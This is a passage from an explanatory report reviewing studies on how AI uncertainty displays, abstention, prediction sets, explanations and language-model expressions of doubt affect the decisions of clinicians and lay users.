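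A real system would make far more of those mistakes. A calibrated model that picks the likelier answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, even for the patients it is least sure about. If its hidden answers were right only 10% of the time, the developer could make them right 90% of the time by reversing them. In the example with 1,000 patients, between 55% and 73% of the hidden answers were right, depending on the threshold.

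The experiment therefore tested abstention under favorable conditions. It removed advice that was almost all bad, and the clinicians still did no better than they had without AI. A hospital's system would also hide a good deal of useful advice, and it would still show confident errors, which score above any threshold. Clinicians would see the same deferral message as in the experiment, so there is no obvious reason to expect fewer missed treatments.

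### Who takes the unanswered cases

Outside experiments, someone also has to spend time on each case the model doesn't answer. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who were using a Google model to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Under the existing system, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and a specialist elsewhere read the images, which could take up to ten weeks. The model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

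The model rejected poor-quality images to protect its accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told the affected patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each attempt was slow because an upload took 60 to 90 seconds.

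Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and the government wanted to screen 60% of those people, or 2.7 million, each year. If a fifth of those screened had to see a specialist because of a poor photograph, each specialist would have 2,700 appointments a year on top of those for people in whom the model had found disease.

During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records and referred only those patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients some unnecessary journeys and worry, but it used specialists' time, which was already scarce in the country.

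A larger Thai study shows that the same kind of screening can work well with that support. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The AI detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so the number of referrals caused by ungradable images is unknown.

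The AI in a screening programme in India had the opposite problem and rejected too few images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The AI rejected only four of these and gave a result for the other 46. High coverage is no advantage if it comes from grading images in which the retina is barely visible. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens, and the AI gave a result for all 21. An "ungradable" result would have been useful to these patients, because a clouded lens is itself a reason to see an eye doctor.

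The largest of these deployments is in German breast screening, where two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and classed 1.5% as highly suspicious. It left the remaining 42% unmarked, for the radiologists to judge without its help.

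When at least one radiologist used the AI, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, and slightly fewer women had to return for further tests. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

The radiologists do not seem to have neglected the unmarked examinations. They spent a median of 30 seconds on them, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal. They could infer from a missing tag that the AI was not sure the mammogram was normal, and this may have prompted a closer look. But unmarked mammograms are also harder to read, so they would take longer anyway. The American clinicians seem to have reacted to a deferral in the opposite way.

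The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less watchful and led them to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither saw the tag. These figures are unadjusted, however, and the counts are small. The possible loss is also much smaller than the overall gain of about ten detected cancers per 10,000 women.

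### Withholding or warning

A model can show a doubtful prediction with a warning instead of hiding it, but people may find an answer hard to resist once they have seen it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with 876 people in which AI advice that appeared automatically reduced how often participants suspended judgment by 33 percentage points. It also reduced their accuracy by 20 points, or by 13 when more was at stake. These participants received no warning, but a warning may not be enough. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people who could see that the model's confidence was low adopted its answers about as often as people who could not.

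In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people to sort photographs from wildlife cameras by whether they contained an animal. Some participants were told that the AI had deferred, some saw its prediction, some got both and some neither. Participants were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. This favours withholding the prediction, but each photograph raised only one question, and Jabbour and colleagues doubt that the result applies to a patient with several possible conditions, where the software hides some predictions and shows others.

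The argument for a warning is that even a weak prediction contains information. Suppose that, on the patients the model is unsure about, the clinician is right 70% of the time and the model 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The clinician should never switch to the model's answer, but will be right 78% of the time when the two agree, which happens for 54% of these patients, and only 61% of the time when they disagree. If the model withheld its prediction, the clinician would not know which of these patients most need another test or a second opinion.

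To benefit, clinicians have to treat disagreement with the model as a reason to check rather than give way. If they gave way in half of the disagreements and ordered no further tests, their accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%. So a warning suits settings where another test is quick and cheap. Where a clinician has to decide at once, withholding the score is safer, provided that its absence does not lead them to overlook the condition. No one has yet compared the two approaches with clinicians, but Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could be repeated with a third group that sees the doubtful scores, clearly marked as doubtful.

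Abstention may also change how people treat the answers a model does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. The advice was always sound, but for some participants the AI skipped decisions at random. Participants who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the advice they did get, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own opinion, while other participants tended to accept less. If clinicians react similarly, abstention could make a specialist more receptive to advice and a newly qualified nurse less so. Jabbour and colleagues found little sign of either effect in their experiment, where clinicians did about equally well with the predictions they saw, which were mostly correct, whether or not the software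 withheld others (83% and 81%).

The German system avoids some of this dilemma by having the radiologist decide first. The AI's warning about a highly suspicious mammogram appears only after the radiologist has judged it unsuspicious. In the group that used the AI, the warning appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had breast cancer.

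## Which forms of display work best?

A hospital can show the uncertainty in a model's prediction as a percentage, a count of similar cases, a list of possible diagnoses or a range, with or without an explanation. Few experiments have compared how these formats affect people's decisions, and most of the participants were students or members of the public.

### Percentages and frequencies

Many people, including physicians, misread percentages, so some psychologists recommend counts such as "8 out of 10 cases like this". Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tried this with 50 mostly young adults who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each judged 15 photographs of moles, three of them cancerous, then saw a neural network's answer and could change their own. The network classified 12 of the 15 correctly.

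One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw the network's raw confidence, such as 82% for one mole, and a third saw the recalibrated figure, 72% for the same mole. The fourth read that the AI would call 72 of 100 such samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. The table covers cases where the participant and the network initially disagreed.

| Display | Did people switch more often when confidence was higher? | Switched to wrong advice |
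|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Calibration alone made no clear difference, perhaps because it changed the percentages by only about eight points on average. Showing the frequency made people rely on the network more when its confidence was higher, but it did not stop them from accepting wrong advice. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

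The network's mistakes help explain this. Its raw confidence was 94%, 82% and 64% in its three wrong answers, so people who let confidence guide them would have leaned toward at least two of the errors. In the 94% case, the network called a cancer benign, although 86% of participants had recognised the cancer before they saw the network's advice.

The frequency also had an effect that can't be seen by counting switches. When a participant and the network agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points out of 100 with no uncertainty display and by 10 points with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points with the frequency. A doctor who agrees with the network has no disagreement to warn of an error, so slightly lower confidence might lead to another test.

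Only about 13 people saw the frequency, which was worded oddly. If a calibrated network gives each of 100 similar moles a 72% chance of being benign, it will label all 100 benign, and about 72 of those labels will be correct. Cao and colleagues instead multiplied 72% by itself to get "51 out of 100", and a reader who remembers only that figure may think the network is little better than a coin toss. Participants did not report understanding the frequency better than the percentages.

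The income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used the simpler "N times out of 10", with much the same result. It had no group that saw percentages, so it can't show which format is better. A review, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, calls the evidence for frequencies over percentages inconclusive. A simple count seems a sensible default, mainly because it takes no extra effort to provide.

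### The model's record on similar cases

A count can also come from the model's record. The developer finds past patients who resemble the current one and reports how often the model was right about them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article about physicians' use of AI, recommends this based on an experiment with 272 participants. According to the article, stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but stating its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

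*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment. The participants were US adults recruited online, not physicians, and they guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone and four groups had a model's help. Everyone made 40 guesses that counted toward a bonus and learned after each one whether it was right. The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases.

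The researchers found "similar" people by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict the first model's mistakes. The tree sorted people by a series of questions about their age, work and so on. People on the same branch counted as similar, and the screen showed the first model's accuracy for that branch beside its overall accuracy.

The confidence score and the record were both below 80% in four of the eight errors, which gave some warning, but both were above 80% in the other four, which was misleading. The last two columns give participants' odds of following the wrong advice, relative to the odds for people who saw only the model's guess.

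| What participants saw | Correct answers | Errors with a warning | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – |
| The model's guess | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Guess and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.38 (could be chance) | 1.31 (could be chance) |
| Guess and confidence | 82.5% | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Guess and record on similar people | 81.5% | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The confidence score and the record helped about equally, and both groups did slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by following the model every time. But both displays did harm when the model was confident but wrong. The record nearly doubled the odds of following these errors. It did less harm than the confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues found that this difference could be due to chance, so the results don't support the later article's claim that the record was especially valuable in these cases.

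The experiment was unlikely to show such an advantage, because the researchers chose cases in which the confidence score and the model's track record agreed. A fair test would need cases in which they conflict, since that is where a track record should be most useful. For example, a model might be 95% confident about a pregnant patient after being right about only 60% of earlier pregnant patients.

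A hospital would also have to decide which patients count as similar. If the model was right about 8 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. A larger group gives a more precise estimate but includes people who resemble the patient less.

The feedback after every guess may also have mattered. People made better decisions with the record or the confidence score but did not report understanding the model better, and *Beyond Confidence Scores* suggests that they learned through exposure to the model rather than explanation. Clinicians often wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, if they learn at all. A hospital could provide some of this feedback in training by using past cases whose outcomes are known.

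### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses that is usually short when the model's uncertainty is low and long when it is high, so the length of the list itself displays the uncertainty.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people did better with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The benefit therefore presumably came from the varying length of the conformal sets.

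In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), people labelled easy photographs no better with prediction sets than with the model's top answer, and sometimes worse. The sets helped with photographs unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. That result is encouraging for hospitals whose patients differ from those in the training data, although the sets' guarantee does not extend to such patients.

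It also matters whether people may answer outside the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, a study of 2,751 people, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found that those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could answer outside it.

A doctor could hardly accept such a rule. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly. The list contains the right diagnosis for 90 of them, and the doctor, choosing from the list, is right about 85% of those 90, which raises the total to 76 or 77. But the other ten patients are certain to get a wrong diagnosis, including any whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without the list. If the doctor may overrule the list, those ten could get the right diagnosis, but some of the benefit will probably be lost.

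All three experiments tested members of the public on everyday material such as photographs of objects. Doctors may find the format more natural, because they already draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A list of three skin diseases could remind a doctor of one they had overlooked.

### Should a risk have its own interval?

A forecast of how many nurses a ward will need can come with a range, and staff can later check whether the actual number fell within it. It is harder to put a range on a 12% risk of a heart attack, because the risk already expresses uncertainty and the patient will either have the heart attack or not. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) discusses whether such an estimate needs its own interval.

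The case for an interval is that the model might have given this patient 5% or 20% instead of 12% if it had been trained on a different sample from the same population. A doctor who sees only "12%" can't tell whether the estimate is based on thousands of similar patients or only a handful. The Australian intensive care doctor who asked for a confidence interval wanted this kind of information.

The argument against showing an interval is that it often shouldn't change the decision. If treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk and the best estimate is 12%, the doctor should treat, whether the interval runs from 11% to 13% or from 4% to 20%. The interval may only make the doctor hesitate, or pick whichever end supports what they already wanted to do. It may also be too narrow, because an interval based only on the size of the training sample leaves out uncertainty from differences between hospitals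 and from the developer's choice of model.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Suppose treatment always prevents the event, and preventing one event justifies treating nine patients who would not have had it. The threshold for treatment is then a 10% risk. In group A, all 100 patients have a 12% risk. In group B, 50 patients have a 4% risk and 50 have a 20% risk, but the model cannot tell them apart and predicts 12% for everyone.

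| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients helped if the doctor treats everyone | 12 | 12 |
| Patients treated needlessly | 88 | 88 |
| Net benefit (9 × helped − treated needlessly) | 20 | 20 |
| Net benefit if a further test first identifies anyone below 10% | 20 | 50 |

An interval adds nothing if a doctor has to decide at once, because everyone in both groups should be treated. If there is time for another test, the test is pointless in group A but very useful in group B, and only an interval would show the difference. An interval is therefore most useful when it appears beside a possible next step, such as the laboratory tests that SepsisLab suggests. A wide interval also gives doctors a reason to put more weight on their own examination of the patient.

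All this assumes that clinicians can read an interval, but many of the hospital staff in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* had trouble with one. The researchers developed a planning tool with help from an experienced shift planner and tested it on 16 people at a hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent. Participants saw the forecasts first as a plain line, then as a line inside a shaded 95% prediction interval, and finally with the interval and a chart comparing last month's forecasts with what had happened.

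Participants scored at least 0.94 out of 1 with every version when picking out the days that needed action, which the tool listed in a summary. The measure penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. With the interval, they scored only 0.38 when picking out the days with the least uncertainty about care, and 0.31 for those with the most uncertainty about absences. A note behind an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

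Participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when they saw the interval, but their answers to the planning questions did not change significantly. The chart of past forecasts may have helped a little. With it, confidence was 4.44, and participants found 75% of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, up from 44%. But they did no better at finding the days with the least uncertainty about care. They always saw the version with the chart after the one with the interval alone, so practice could account for the improvement.

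### Do explanations help?

Clinicians ask for the reasons behind a prediction more often than for its certainty, so a developer may want to show both. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the combination on 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese university. Each student worked through 15 exam cases with five possible answers each, dividing 100% among the answers before and after seeing advice from ChatGPT-4o. The advice was right in 73% of cases.

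Some students saw a single recommended answer, and others saw probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. Half of the advice came with a written explanation. The table shows the average final probability that students assigned to the right answer.

| What students saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| One answer and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
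| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Across both formats, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when it was wrong. The AI's explanations were equally fluent for good and bad advice, so students had little to help them tell the two apart. Explanations hurt accuracy most among students who had been right at first. When the AI wrongly contradicted these students, 35.7% ended on the right answer without an explanation, compared with 21.3% with one.

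Students who saw probabilities were misled somewhat less by wrong advice but also gained less from right advice, so their overall accuracy was about the same as with a single answer. The pharmacists who saw a histogram showed a similar general caution. Khanna and colleagues treat the single answer and the probabilities as carrying the same information. If they are right, the probabilities could remind students that the AI might be wrong, but not show them in which cases.

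Khanna and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that uncertainty makes the harm from explanations worse. The loss from explanations was 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 with a single answer, but given the sampling error they report, the gap could be chance. Students who saw probabilities with an explanation also did no worse on wrong advice than students who saw a single answer without one (11.6% against 10.4%).

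On these figures, explanations raise average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, because the gain of 6.3 points on right answers then outweighs the loss of 4.9 on wrong ones. Most medical models would exceed that rate overall but fall below it on their least certain answers. A developer could therefore leave out the explanation when a calibrated model's confidence is very low, which would be one way to provide the selective explanations that Khanna and colleagues recommend. One experiment is too little evidence for setting the cut-off at 44%, though, and it would need to be higher where following wrong advice does more harm than missing right advice.

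Other experiments mostly found the same harm, but their results on the benefit differ. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays, and found that written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. Even when the AI's answer was wrong, an explanation that contained correct information about the image could persuade people to accept that answer.

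Experienced doctors may be better at resisting bad advice from AI. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a skin disease study in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and cut it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, and more experienced physicians were more resistant. Even so, the clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, with no explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. People also relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before making their own assessment, which is another reason to ask for the clinician's opinion first.

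A picture of what influenced the model may not help clinicians even when it exposes an obvious fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some explanations highlighted low bone density when the question was whether the patient had pneumonia. Clinicians who saw such explanations did not recover the lost accuracy.

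### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Explaining a model's uncertainty might be less likely to make people overconfident than explaining its prediction, because it gives them reasons to doubt the prediction rather than believe it. Wang and colleagues tested this with five medical experts and a model that identifies blood cells. The explanation highlights the part of the image that contributed most to the uncertainty. In one example, the model had misidentified a cell, and the explanation marked the cell's nucleus, whose indented shape is typical of immature cells and unusual in mature ones.

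Each expert answered nine questions. They first saw the cell, the prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation and said whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence.

| The model's prediction | Uncertainty score | Effect of the explanation on experts' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | Mostly helpful: confidence tended to rise |
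| Wrong | High | Mostly helpful: confidence tended to fall |
| Wrong | Low | Mixed |

Before they saw any explanation, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent overreliance. But in half of those 30 responses, the wrong prediction had a low uncertainty score, which gave the experts no warning. The study also had no group without scores, so the scores may have prevented other mistakes.

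The explanations helped least when the model was confident but wrong. In four of the 15 responses to these errors, experts became more confident in the wrong prediction, and in all four they said that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. They seem to have taken this match as a sign that the model was reliable, although a model can be unsure about the right part of a cell and still misidentify the cell. The Danish psychologists similarly trusted their tool more when it agreed with them.

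The experts did not give a new diagnosis after the explanation, so the study measured changes in their confidence but not in their decisions. Explaining uncertainty is still promising where the explanation points to something the clinician can check, such as a highlighted nucleus that a haematologist can look at again. The neurosurgeons who liked certainty maps valued them for the same reason.

### How much detail to show

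Extra information takes up attention even when it doesn't change a decision. In the nurse scheduling study, the tool also suggested six changes to a draft rota, with or without a few words of explanation such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident.

When there were explanations, however, the median share of viewing time that they spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. On average, they looked at the screen's three main areas for a total of about 162 seconds with either version, so the explanations seem to have taken time from the rota instead of adding to the work.

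The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the rota by eye. That would help if the suggestions were sound, but planners also need to look at the rota to catch what the tool has missed, such as a nurse who can't work with a particular colleague. The researchers did not count such mistakes, so the study can't show whether the planners saved effort or merely checked less.

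Participants had the least trouble with the summary of days that needed action. A designer could put such a summary first and leave the intervals and past forecasts for users who open them. This would also suit the Australian intensive care staff who wanted to be able to skip explanations. But a busy nurse may never see the uncertainty if it appears only after a click, so the summary should include a short warning next to any day with an unusually uncertain forecast.

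## What happens when a language model expresses doubt?

A busy user can skip a percentage or shaded band shown beside a prediction. A language model can instead write its doubt into the answer, as in "I'm not sure, but the drug seems safe". But a model can write "I'm not sure" whether or not it is likely to be wrong. The phrase helps only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones, so developers first need a way to measure the model's confidence.

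### Where the confidence comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three usual sources for estimates of a language model's uncertainty: the probabilities of the model's words, a number or phrase the model gives when asked how confident it is, and agreement among repeated answers.

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. If a question has four options, a developer can rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D so that they add up to one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.42, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.04, which add up to 0.70, and the rest is spread over other words. The model's confidence in A is then 0.42 ÷ 0.70, or 60%.

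A model's confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can take many forms. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which makes it look less sure of the diagnosis than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by giving the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and comparing the probabilities of those two words.

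Asking a model how sure it is works even when the developer has no access to the word probabilities. But a reply such as "90%" is also text the model generated, and Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which such replies were less accurate than word probabilities.

To measure agreement, a developer asks the model the same question many times and compares the meanings of the answers. If eight answers out of ten name the same drug, agreement is 80%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and the method misses any false claim that the model repeats every time, just as an ensemble misses a mistake that all its members share.

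Steyvers and colleagues tested how well word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o scored between 0.75 and 0.78, which means the wrong answer had the higher confidence in roughly one pair out of four. These models are now several generations old, and the questions came from general-knowledge tests and trivia, so a hospital can't assume that a current model would get the same score on clinical questions.

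### How often models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

- guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely on this measure. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the October figures, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the November figures.

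| Model | Developer | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

Newer models do not always guess less. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy, but the rate then rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate also rose between Argon and Carbon. Models may guess partly because of how people test them. Artificial Analysis points out that a test which rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones encourages developers to have their models attempt every question.

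The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. The table below applies three guessing rates to 1,000 questions, using invented numbers of correct answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, guesses 60% of the time | 650 | 210 | 140 | 24% |
| Knows less, guesses 10% of the time | 500 | 50 | 450 | 9% |
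| Knows very little, guesses 1% of the time | 50 | 10 | 940 | 17% |

The last row is plausible. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in September 2026, at 1%. A hospital comparing chatbots would want both the guessing rate and the last column for clinical questions. It should also test the whole product, because a tool that looks up guidelines before answering may guess less than its underlying model does when answering from memory.

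### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether the wording of doubt matters. They asked 404 people recruited online to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most participants also saw an answer from a fictional "AI system A", with links to sources. The AI's answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers chose questions so that four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

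One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers opened with a doubtful phrase, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The last group worked without AI.

| | No AI | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
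| Right answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. When the doubt was phrased impersonally, agreement also fell and accuracy also rose, but those changes could be due to chance.

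The researchers attached the doubt to answers at random, so it could not have helped anyone identify the wrong ones. People in the first-person group were right about as often when the AI expressed doubt (75.7%) as when it did not (73.6%), and well above the 63.9% of the group that saw no doubt. So the phrase seems to have made people warier of the whole system, much as the histogram did with the pharmacists. That wariness helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong. It brought people back to roughly the accuracy of those who had no AI, who also spent about half a minute less on each question.

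With a more accurate model, the same wariness could do harm. People would reject more right answers and have fewer wrong ones to catch.

Agreement with particular answers followed a slightly different pattern. In the impersonal group, it fell from 84.7% for answers without doubt to 70.9% for answers with it. In the first-person group, it fell only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance. If impersonal doubt lowers trust in the answer it accompanies but not in the system as a whole, it might suit a model that is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt. But other measures don't fit this explanation as well. In both groups, people had less confidence in answers that expressed doubt and reported using them less, and in the first-person group they also turned more often to their own web searches (34.1% against 23.0%).

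First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. One participant found it "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. Similarly, Van der Bles and colleagues found that expressing doubt about official statistics in words reduced trust more than giving a numerical range did.

### What readers take from the wording

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often readers rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists the rates for various opening phrases, including 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". Every figure in the list is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order of the stronger phrases means little. British readers may also take "quite sure" as weaker than American readers do. A developer who wants a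 phrase to convey 70% confidence would have to test it on its intended readers.

Steyvers and colleagues studied the gap between a model's measured confidence and the confidence readers infer from its text. They recruited 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the topics. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

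Readers given the models' ordinary explanations separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' word probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The word probabilities contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey to readers.

In a second round of experiments, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers adjusted their estimates to the wording, but they were also more confident when the explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when there was none. The extra text did not help them judge. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. A long, fluent explanation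 after "I am not sure" may therefore weaken the warning.

The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's word probabilities. The rule has two thresholds:

- confidence at or below the lower threshold: "I am not sure"
- confidence between the two thresholds: "I am somewhat sure"
- confidence above the upper threshold: "I am sure"

They applied this rule by keeping only the ratings in which a reader had happened to see the matching phrase. In those ratings, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

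This is more encouraging than the result with random doubt, because here the phrase carried information about the particular answer. But no participant had a session in which the wording always matched. The effect could be larger in such a session, since readers could learn how much to rely on each phrase. It could also fade if they stopped noticing the phrases.

### Marking doubtful steps and words

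An answer to a medical question usually contains several claims, and a single expression of doubt at the start doesn't show the reader which ones to check. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Knowing which claims are most likely to be wrong would help the reader more than distrusting them all equally.

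Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether finer marking helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, again with links, a search tool and AI answers of which half were wrong. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers excluded anyone with a medical job and required experience with language models. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of these displays:

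- a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, which the model gave when asked
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage that the model gave for each step
- the text with uncertain words shaded red, based on the word probabilities

The table shows how often people ended up with the AI's answer. The last column shows their calculated accuracy if they had reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times in ten.

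| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers right | If the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 79% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 73% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 79% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 84% |

No display reliably changed accuracy. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but people agreed more with both right and wrong answers. This looks like an advantage in the last column only because agreeing with an accurate AI is usually right. Someone who simply copied that AI would score 90%. A display that makes people agree with the AI more often will look helpful or harmful depending on how often the AI in the experiment is wrong, even if it never helps anyone spot an error.

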